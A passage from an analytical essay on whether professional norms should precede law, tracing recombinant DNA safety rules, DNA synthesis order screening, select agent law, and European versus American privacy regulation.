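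4. Did the law work? Compliance has been high, at least on paper, and durability is excellent, since the system has lasted more than fifty years and spread across the government. Harm to subjects has probably fallen, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the boards. On compliance and durability, the Act is a counterexample to the necessity version. A defender of that version could reply that committee review was already settled practice, but would then have to accept that a funding agency can settle a practice by requiring it.

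## Biosafety: recombinant DNA research and the screening of gene orders

Biologists fit the norms-first view better than doctors did. In 1974 the researchers who had learned to join DNA from different species postponed some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed, and within two years they had detailed safety rules. Since 2009 the largest companies that make DNA to order have screened their orders and customers, although hardly any law requires it. But neither norm became a national statute. Bills on recombinant DNA failed in Congress in 1978, and Congress had passed none on gene orders by the end of 2026. Federal officials instead attached rules to research funding, as they had done with hospital review committees in 1966.

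### The pause of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he postponed that step.

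Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a method simple enough for many ordinary laboratories to use. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee to do so. In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, called for an international meeting.

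As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied with the pause, even though a laboratory that cheated could have gained several months on its rivals. That makes it a better example of people following a norm against their own interests than anything in the history of medical consent. The pause also had unusual advantages, because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on the same funders and journals, and there was nothing yet to sell. The scientists also knew the pause would probably last only until the meeting.

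### Asilomar and the containment levels

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists, with some journalists and a few lawyers. Many disliked the idea of rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end with little to replace it, and Joshua Lederberg worried that any guidelines would become legislation. On the last evening the lawyers explained that a laboratory whose experiment injured people could face ruinous lawsuits, and that scientists would not judge whether it had been careful. The next morning the participants approved the organisers' draft with few dissenters. So general law, which already applied to their laboratories, helped produce the norm.

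Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the agreed principles that June. Research could resume, apart from a few experiments that seemed too dangerous, but the precautions had to match the estimated risk. NIH turned this into guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment:

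| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and the usual care with microbes |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and more care to avoid spray and droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows inward, controlled entry, and ventilated cabinets for risky steps |
| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers on the way out and sterilised waste |

The second barrier was biological. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and did badly in the human gut. An EK2 strain had further defects, so that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. An EK2 strain became EK3 once tests in animals and people had confirmed its weakness. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built the first EK2 strain. He disabled the genes for several things a bacterium needs, including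 part of its cell wall, so that it could grow only on nutrients supplied by a laboratory.

Researchers could use a weaker physical barrier if they used a stronger biological one, and vice versa. For example, to clone random pieces of monkey DNA, they needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. NIH also prohibited some work, including cloning the genes for potent toxins, deliberately releasing modified organisms and, with exceptions, growing them in cultures of more than ten litres.

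These rules were more precise than the medical codes. A biologist could look up an experiment and find out what kind of laboratory and which bacteria it required, while a doctor who read the Declaration of Helsinki still had to decide whether asking for consent would upset the patient. The levels were based mostly on guesses about risk, but people could apply them.

NIH could impose the guidelines only on institutions it funded, because no statute gave it authority over other laboratories. Its grant terms required a university to set up a biosafety committee and check that its researchers used the right containment, and a university that failed to do so could lose funds. Other federal agencies adopted the same terms. A company that paid for its own research could legally ignore the guidelines, and Boyer had helped found one such company, Genentech, two months before they appeared. Most companies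 said they would follow the rules, and NIH later set up a voluntary scheme to review their projects.

Academic scientists did not always follow the rules. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard team, cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier, but outsiders heard about it only when *Science* reported it that autumn. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed. He had to resign as division head and lost several grants. By then it was hard to separate the profession's disapproval from the funder's power.

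### Cambridge turns the guidelines into law

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its biologists, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, opposed the plan, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings. The city council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 experiments, and the city appointed a review board of residents who did no such research, including a nurse, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and a professor of urban policy. The board questioned experts on both sides for several months.

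In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, such as requiring at least an EK2 strain for all P3 experiments. The council passed an ordinance along those lines on 7 February. It applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the research, and set up a city committee to oversee the laboratories.

This is a straightforward case of codification, and good evidence for the help version of the norms-first claim. Residents with no training in the subject produced a workable law in about seven months, and could hardly have done so if they had needed to invent the containment levels themselves. They also improved on the norm by covering companies outside NIH's authority. The law did not drive the industry away. The city revised it in 1981 as biotechnology companies began to arrive, and Cambridge became one of the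 industry's main centres with the ordinance still in force.

### Why Congress passed nothing, and the rules relaxed

A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that no existing law covered all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate the work, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to extend the NIH guidelines to private laboratories under the health department. Rogers's approach was much closer to Cambridge's.

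Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills, and the evidence was also changing. Infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and most concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own under natural conditions, which suggested that the technique was less novel than people had feared. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and none of the bills became law.

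NIH first loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, when it also added more members of the public to its advisory committee. In an experiment published soon afterwards, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus was. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest containment level. The guidelines are still in use, with biosafety committees at each institution, and their title has covered synthetic DNA since 2013.

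The relaxation supports one of the main arguments for putting norms first. NIH was able to correct an overestimate of risk within a few years, and the correction might have taken much longer if Congress had written the P levels into statute. But Rogers's bill would have let officials set the levels, and they could have changed them almost as easily, so the argument counts against detailed statutes more than against legislating in 1977.

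### How well Asilomar worked

Asilomar's admirers credit the participants with acting before a disaster, letting research resume and earning the public's trust. The first two points are fair, but the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the precautions worked. If most of the experiments were harmless, as biologists came to believe, looser rules would not have led to an epidemic either.

Critics complain that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided what to discuss. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group. The organisers chose whom to invite, and technicians and cleaners, who would have been among the first exposed to an escaped microbe, had no vote. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, had asked in an open letter for wider participation. At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, limited the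 discussion to laboratory accidents, excluding biological weapons and the alteration of human genes.

This narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since 150 people could not have settled the ethics of gene therapy in four days. But it left out the danger of weapons. The Soviet government was then building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering on disease agents. Neither a professional norm nor a US statute would have stopped it. The omission had more effect on later policy. For decades biologists and their funders treated safety mainly as containing accidents, and had few habits or procedures for asking whether a customer or colleague meant harm.

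The charge that Asilomar kept legislators away is only half right. Some participants hoped their own rules would make a statute unnecessary, and many scientists lobbied against the bills two years later. But the scientists had made their worries public in the 1974 letter, which gave up much of their control over what happened next. Without the letter, Cambridge's councillors might not have known there was anything to regulate.

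### How companies screen gene orders

Biologists can order genes online from companies that make the DNA chemically and mail it to them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the security worry to 2002, when researchers at Stony Brook, in New York, assembled a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered. Specialists had known for twenty years that this was probably possible, but Eckard Wimmer, the group's leader, meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make a weapon "without needing the real thing".

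A company that screens gene orders checks that the customer is who they claim to be and is not on a government list of barred buyers. It also uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match is a dangerous sequence, a human expert reviews the order and may ask the customer what the DNA is for and whether their institution knows about it. The company then fills or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious customer to the FBI.

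Sequences of concern are hard to define because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones. A broad definition produces false alarms that experts have to clear by hand, while a narrow one lets dangerous orders through. A federal advisory board found in 2006 that scientists did not agree on how to identify such sequences. In 2010 the National Academies judged it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

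### From a newspaper's order to an industry protocol

Congress legislated on one part of the problem before the companies had agreed on anything. In December 2004 it criminalised unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The statute defined the virus as anything that contained more than 85 percent of its gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. Companies worried that they might commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later. The episode illustrates why supporters of putting norms before law fear that legislators will draw technical lines before anyone has tested them.

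In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome and had it posted to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before something bad happened. The consortium agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually stopped operating.

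A second group, founded by five German firms, drafted a code under which human experts would review worrying matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers announced a cheaper method that automatically compared orders with a fixed list. Critics replied that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the method within a few months. Competition was lowering the standard, and other practitioners raised it again without help from a regulator.

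That November the two manufacturers joined three others in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol. Members agreed to screen every gene order and every customer, have an expert review possible pathogens, and keep records for eight years. The US health department published draft guidance eight days later and a final version in October 2010. Officials had chosen voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies already met.

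### How much of the market follows the protocol

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's 2009 announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put the five founders' combined share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. The figure is still used, but it is weak. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the research consortium EBRC, cautions that it comes from the industry group itself and that the true share of screened orders is unknown. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers from a similar market-share estimate that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This assumes that every member screens reliably and that no company outside the group screens at all.

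The 80 percent figure also appears as a target, but for the share of companies that screen rather than their share of the market. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that roughly 80 percent of providers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim to have more than 80 percent of companies screening by 2030. The 2009 figure does not mean that the industry has reached this goal, because a few large firms can hold 80 percent of a market while most of the small ones do not screen.

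Whether 80 percent would be enough depends on what a malicious buyer knows. If four in five companies screen orders and the buyer picks one at random, the order has an 80 percent chance of being screened, and a refusal may lead to a call from the FBI. A buyer who knows which companies don't screen can avoid the checks. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that keep buyers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

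The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that companies that skip screening have a cost advantage over those that pay for it. That advantage has grown because the price of DNA has fallen steeply while expert review of a flagged order costs as much as before, so screening takes up a larger share of the price. A screening norm can last for a while under this pressure if the leading firms fear for their reputations, but the firms with the least to lose have not adopted it.

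Screening also fails at some companies that do it. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested 38 companies with disguised orders for DNA from which a skilled person could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 agreed to supply it, including 12 members of the consortium. The consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from a respected university laboratory and had checked the customer correctly. That is a reasonable defence of the customer check, but it does not explain why so few companies noticed the sequences. Separate interviews with 18 companies found that they took screening seriously but used methods that differed in sensitivity.

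Some biologists doubt that screening gene orders matters much. Building a virus from purchased DNA takes practical skill that a database can't supply, and someone who wants a pathogen can get it elsewhere, for instance from nature. Epstein and colleagues expect the need for skill to offer less protection as AI models give better laboratory advice. Nobody is known to have used made-to-order DNA in an attack, so there is no record of injuries that screening could have reduced.

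### From guidance to funding conditions

In 2015 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that most companies followed the voluntary screening guidance and that the government could strengthen it without a new law. Federally funded scientists buy a very large share of the DNA sold in the United States. If they were required to buy only from companies that screen orders, most companies would have a strong reason to screen.

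California tried a small version in 2022, telling its state university system to write purchasing rules that favour companies with safeguards. Maryland had considered a stronger bill in 2021, with licences for companies and fines of up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after the state's technology association argued that the matter belonged to the federal government. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, testified for the Maryland bill, although in 2010 she had welcomed the voluntary guidance as cheap and adaptable and had wanted the government to resist calls for stricter oversight.

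In October 2023 the federal health department expanded its guidance to cover RNA, shorter pieces of DNA, and benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA or RNA. But the guidance differed from the consortium's protocol, both were voluntary, and no law specified what a company had to do about a worrying order (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2024).

President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same month, led to the first national screening requirement. Under a framework that the White House published in 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screened orders, starting on 26 April 2025. The companies only had to attest that they did so. President Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025, before officials had produced the technical standards and tests it called for. In May, days after the requirement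 was due to start, he withdrew the framework in another order and told officials to replace it by August.

They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who could not tell whether the 2023 guidance still applied. The consortium had been running its protocol for more than fifteen years and had updated it in 2024 to match the framework, so the lack of a norm did not cause the delay.

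The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Suppliers need certification to sell to federally funded life scientists. They must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and for up to five years afterwards. False assurances may count as fraud because compliance affects federal payments.

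*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, describes qualified support for the policy from outside experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money for its new duties. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, though a buyer might still split an order among several suppliers. Gronvall noted that synthesisers already in use are exempt and that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without ordering DNA.

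### What a funding condition can and cannot do

A funding condition falls between a norm and a law. An agency can impose one without a vote in Congress, and a researcher who ignores it can lose a career's worth of grants. But it doesn't bind anyone who works without the agency's money. That gap was small at first for the 1976 guidelines, because nearly all the research depended on federal grants. It is more serious for gene orders, since someone who wants to start an epidemic is unlikely to seek federal funding. The policy affects that person only if suppliers decide it is simpler to screen everyone.

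Some funding conditions last much longer than others. The NIH guidelines have lasted fifty years, while the 2024 framework barely came into effect. Both rested on executive decisions, but the guidelines belonged to an agency whose staff revised them regularly, and the framework depended on a presidential order that the next president disliked. Vague drafting can also undermine a funding condition as easily as a statute. In August 2026 the government issued new terms for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the wording would cause confusion.

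Two bills in Congress would close the gap for gene orders. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first, S. 3741, in January 2026. It directs the Commerce Department to require screening by every provider (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Companies that disobeyed could face civil penalties of up to $750,000 (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). Neither has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

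The Senate bill would largely codify existing practice. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS commends senators new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026) observes that many leading US firms already meet the bill's standards. Major synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. They already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Apart from testing the rules, then, norms can help law by giving companies a commercial interest in its passage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses the accompanying risk that these companies will shape the rules to suit themselves.

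The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance and is also voluntary. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require companies to screen orders and verify customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. As of mid-2026, the proposal was still under negotiation.

### The law on dangerous pathogens

The United States regulated living pathogens much earlier and in nearly the opposite order. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with links to white supremacists, used a laboratory letterhead to order plague bacteria by post from a non-profit supplier. The supplier grew suspicious when he kept asking about the delivery, and the police recovered the vials unopened. It was legal for a private person to own plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

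Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and control their transfer. Laboratories that already had them could keep them without telling anyone. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. A June 2002 law required every laboratory with select agents to register and secure them, and the FBI to check the people with access.

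Laboratories had official manuals on avoiding infection, but microbiologists had no settled norm about who should be allowed to possess a pathogen, and many had exchanged samples informally for years. Two frightening events led to the law, much as scandal had led to law in medicine. Laboratories have complied fairly well, registering or destroying their stocks, and the programme has lasted more than twenty years, though with some bad lapses. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it was dead.

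It is unknown whether the law has prevented attacks, because such attacks were rare before it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access, who died before any trial. The new checks might not have excluded him. Still, the law's compliance record and durability are clearer evidence against the necessity version than those of the National Research Act, because no funding agency had spent eight years getting laboratories used to the rules.

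The select agent law came before the screening norm and helped to create it. Gene companies needed to know which sequences to look for, and the first screening software compared orders with the genomes on the select agent list. The 2010 guidance relied on that list and on export controls so that companies would not have to decide for themselves what was dangerous. Officials even took the eight-year period for keeping records from the time limit for prosecutions under an older weapons law.

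### The four questions for each story

For recombinant DNA, the binding law is the Cambridge ordinance of 1977.

1. Did norms exist before the law? Yes. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, agreed on principles in 1975 and had detailed guidelines in 1976.
2. Were the norms settled? Mostly. Researchers agreed on the levels, could apply them to a given experiment and usually obeyed, though from 1976 their grants depended on it.
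3. What brought the law about? Harvard's plan for a laboratory alarmed residents, and the city then codified the guidelines with additions. Nationally, scientists' lobbying and reassuring evidence stopped the bills.
4. Did the law work? It did well on compliance and durability. Its effect on harm is impossible to judge, because most of the experiments were probably safe anyway.

For gene synthesis, most of the answers concern a law that does not yet exist.

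1. Did norms exist before the law? Yes, since 2009 at the latest, although they drew on earlier law about pathogens. The 2004 smallpox statute came before them.
2. Were the norms settled? Only among the leading companies. They agree that everyone should screen, but not fully on which sequences matter, and some of their competitors don't screen at all.
3. What brought the law about? No general law has passed in the United States. Worries about AI and the complaints of companies that pay for screening are behind the current bills, which would codify much of the protocol.
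4. Did the law work? The smallpox statute has lasted, but it confused the companies it affected. The funding condition of November 2026 is too new to judge. After seventeen years the voluntary protocol has still not reached the whole market, which weakens the idea that a norm will spread by itself if legislators wait.

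## Privacy: European law first, American self-regulation first

Privacy comes closer to allowing a comparison than medicine or biology, which each took only one path. Europe and the United States began to keep computerised files on people at about the same time, but they introduced law and self-regulation in opposite orders. European legislatures began passing binding laws in 1970, before data protection was an occupation, and the regulators and company officers whose posts those laws created worked out the details afterwards. Congress bound federal agencies in 1974 but left most companies to regulate themselves. The companies did little for twenty years, and most of the programmes they launched in the late 1990s had closed or declined within a decade.

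The comparison is imperfect because European rules on sending data abroad put pressure on American companies, and European companies later copied American practices. It is also much easier to find out what the laws required than whether people ended up with more privacy.

### The first laws and the jobs they created

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. Its government was building computer centres to pool official records, and legislators worried about the power this would give officials. The law was short and covered only the state's own files. Officials had to keep the files from unauthorised people, citizens could have errors corrected, and an independent commissioner monitored compliance with both rules.

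Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, after a public row over the 1970 census. Any company or agency that wanted to keep a computerised register of people needed a licence from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board, which could set conditions for each register.

Neither legislature had a settled norm to copy. Doctors, bankers and civil servants had old duties of confidentiality, but nobody had agreed on what an organisation should be allowed to do with a computer that combined separate sets of files. Sweden mistakenly required a licence for every register, which was feasible when a computer filled a room but not once offices everywhere had one. Parliament dropped the requirement for most ordinary registers in 1982 and replaced the whole Act in 1998. People who want norms to come first warn about this kind of early mistake, but Parliament made the main correction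 after only nine years, and the Board kept its staff and experience throughout.

West Germany's federal law of 1977 created the job of company data protection officer. In *Privacy in Europe*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) describe how the rule worked when they interviewed German officers. A company with more than nine people processing personal data by computer had to appoint an officer, who checked new projects, trained staff and handled complaints. The officer reported directly to top management, which could not punish the officer for unwelcome advice. A company that appointed nobody, or somebody unqualified, risked a fine of €50,000. Trade associations drafted more detailed rules and standard contracts and negotiated them with the regulators. German companies therefore developed their working norms in order to carry out a statute.

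The statute alone did not make the officers powerful. One of them guessed that more than half of the companies that needed an officer had none, and estimated the likely fine at about €10,000, adding "who cares?" Some companies hired an outsider because an outsider was easier to dismiss. The officers gained influence after new laws made companies disclose security breaches and the press covered several scandals, though the rule that created their job had not changed.

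In 1995 the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to pass a law meeting a common minimum. Companies could process personal data only on certain grounds, such as consent or a contract, for stated purposes and in proportion to them. The results varied widely. Bamberger and Mulligan found that Spanish and French companies, under the same Directive as German ones, treated privacy mostly as paperwork for the regulator and gave their own experts little influence.

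The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in 2016 and applied from 2018, replaced the Directive with one law for the whole Union. It raised the maximum fine to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It also made data protection officers compulsory for public bodies, and for companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. By then Germany had forty years of experience with such officers, so the GDPR codified a working practice that an earlier law had created. The EU later took a similar route with AI, passing a law first and using a code of practice to fill in the details.

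### The fair information practices

In the United States, the first widely accepted privacy principles came from a government committee. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which also wrote the research rules of 1974, appointed the committee in 1972 to study computerised records. Its July 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of five principles, which EPIC's *The Code of Fair Information Practices* reprints. Congress turned them into duties for federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* traces how it did so for each principle.

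| Principle of 1973 | Duty of federal agencies from 1974 |
|---|---|
| No organisation may keep a secret system of records on people | Publish a notice describing each system |
| People can find out what a record contains and how the organisation uses it | Let people inspect and copy their records |
| People can refuse new uses of information they gave for another purpose | Get written consent before disclosing a record, with exceptions |
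| People can correct their records | Consider each request for a correction, and explain a refusal |
| The organisation keeps its data reliable and prevents misuse | Keep records accurate, relevant and secure |

Agencies also had to tell people whether they were obliged to answer a question and what would happen to the answer (*Creative Computing*, 1976). The widest exception let an agency share a record without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it had collected the information. Agencies tended to interpret this broadly.

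Although a computer scientist, Willis Ware, chaired the committee, these principles were not professional norms, because they described what record-keepers ought to do and few of them did it. The committee wanted a statute with penalties for all automated systems of personal data, public and private, rather than a code for companies to try out first. A Senate bill would have covered companies too and set up a federal privacy board. In the months after Watergate, Congress settled for a law that covered federal agencies and created a temporary study commission.

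The statute followed the principles by about seventeen months, and agencies had not spent years testing the code in between. A short, clear text that a committee had thought through helped the legislators. This fits the claim that earlier professional norms help lawmaking only loosely, since neither a profession nor a trial period produced the text.

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines that expanded the code. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, list the eight principles:

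- collection limitation and data quality;
- purpose specification and use limitation;
- security safeguards and openness;
- individual participation and accountability.

The guidelines were not binding, but European governments already had similar laws or soon passed them. The United States endorsed the guidelines, but Congress passed laws only for particular kinds of records. It had regulated credit files in 1970, and it protected video rental records in 1988 after a newspaper published a list of films a Supreme Court nominee had rented. Laws on medical and financial records followed in the 1990s. Companies could mostly do as they liked with other personal data.

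A 1994 study of privacy practices in seven American firms by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith, summarised by Bamberger and Mulligan, gives some idea of what companies did with that freedom. The firms had no policy in several important areas, and they often failed to follow the policies they had. Executives left the subject to middle managers, one of whom admitted that they usually did not know the right answer and would "just try something". Seven firms are a small sample, but the fair information practices were more than twenty years old by then, and a settled norm should have been visible in at least some of the firms.

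### What the website surveys found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began holding workshops on online privacy in 1995. It wanted companies to regulate themselves, and in March 1998 its staff checked more than 1,400 websites to see whether they were doing so. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues reported the results to Congress. In a sample of 674 American commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, 14 percent gave some notice of what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71 percent disclosed something about what they did with the information, according to the FTC's announcement.

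The figures for children's sites were the most alarming. Of 212 sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children, but only 23 percent told children to ask their parents first, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control. One site asked children whether they had been given stocks or savings bonds and whether their parents owned mutual funds.

The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later. The Act requires sites to notify parents and get their consent before collecting information from children under 13. For everyone else's data, the FTC gave the industry more time to regulate itself. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky (1999) told Congress the next year that self-regulation was "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of ensuring fair practices, given how fast the technology was changing.

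By early 2000 the FTC had boiled the fair information practices down to four:

- notice of what a site collects and why;
- choice about further uses;
- access to one's own data;
- security.

Its staff then read the privacy statements of two groups of busy sites. The results appeared that May in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

| | Random sample (335 sites) | Busiest sites (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Collected identifying information | 97% | 99% |
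| Made any statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Posted a privacy policy | 62% | 97% |
| Offered notice and choice (of sites that collected identifying information) | 41% | 60% |
| Offered all four practices, at least in part (same base) | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a privacy programme | 8% | 45% |

Some of the norm's apparently fast spread, from 14 to 88 percent of sites in two years, comes from a change of sample. The 1998 survey drew on all commercial sites, and the 2000 survey only on those with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Among the most popular sites, where the comparison is fairer, the share still rose substantially, from 71 to 100 percent. But these figures cover only what sites wrote. The staff counted any statement at all, even "This is a secure order form", and did not check whether sites kept their promises. Commissioner Thomas Leary added, in *The Federal Trade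 Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy*, that the mere mention of privacy might lead people to think a site protected them when it did not.

Three of the five commissioners concluded that self-regulation could not bring the whole market up to the standard of its leaders. They asked Congress to make the four practices compulsory through a general statute, with an agency writing the details. Orson Swindle, in his *Dissenting Statement*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority was abandoning self-regulation without good reason. Timothy Muris, who became chairman in 2001, chose to enforce existing laws instead of seeking new ones, and Congress passed no general privacy law.

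### How the industry's programmes ended

In *Many Failures*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Gellman and Dixon (2011) traced what happened to several programmes that companies had set up to show that they could police themselves.

In 1997 fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or locating people formed the Individual Reference Services Group. They promised annual reviews but did not publish the reports on the group's website. The group closed in 2001, saying that a new financial privacy law had made it unnecessary, although Gellman and Dixon point out that the law did not cover its members' business. The Network Advertising Initiative, for companies that track people across websites to target advertisements, began with twelve members and had two by 2002. It revived around 2008, when the FTC took an interest again. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, which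 IBM, Ford and others founded in 2000, lasted about two years.

BBBOnLine, an offshoot of the Better Business Bureaus, ran the most serious programme. It verified members' practices and settled customers' complaints. By 2000 it had licensed its seal to 244 companies, a tiny fraction of those online, and it stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its strict rules put companies off. If they are right, demanding programmes had trouble attracting members.

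According to the World Privacy Forum's review, programmes appeared when regulators threatened to act and faded when the threat passed. The dates fit this pattern well. But the Forum campaigns for stronger privacy protection, and its review counts every programme that closed as a failure, though a programme can also close because others have taken over its work. The review also leaves out TRUSTe, the largest seal programme, which grew from about 1,200 websites in 2000 to more than 5,000 by 2013. Including TRUSTe would not improve the record much, because in 2014 the FTC charged it with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

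*Privacy Self Regulation* (Hoofnagle, 2005), written for the campaign group EPIC, gives a better test of whether companies followed a norm they had accepted. In 1997 the Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, announced that future members would have to publish a privacy policy and let customers opt out of information sharing. The following year, EPIC looked at 76 new members. Forty had websites, and only eight of those met the requirements.

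Hoofnagle also compares two ways of stopping unwanted sales calls. The same association ran a list of people who did not want to be called. People had to post a letter or pay a fee to join, and only the association's members had to respect it. It gathered 4.8 million names in 17 years. In 2003 the FTC opened a binding national registry that was free and took a phone call or a few clicks to join. It gained 10 million numbers on its first day and had more than 80 million by early 2005. Enrolment measures how easy a list is to join rather than how many calls it stops, and the registry later did little against fraudulent callers who ignored it. Even so, the FTC reached far more people with the same basic idea. The industry's list had shown that the idea was workable, which supports the help version, but the industry had little reason to make it work well.

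### A profession grows under a vague law

Up to about 2000, then, the American record suggests that companies left to themselves do not settle a norm that costs them money. The best evidence against this comes from the years that followed. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, published in 2011, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at American companies whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Congress had still passed no general privacy law, but large companies, in sharp contrast to Smith's seven firms, now had senior privacy executives with staff and budgets. A summary of the study in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2021) gives the number of privacy professionals as 6,500. Two years later their main association had over 12,000 members.

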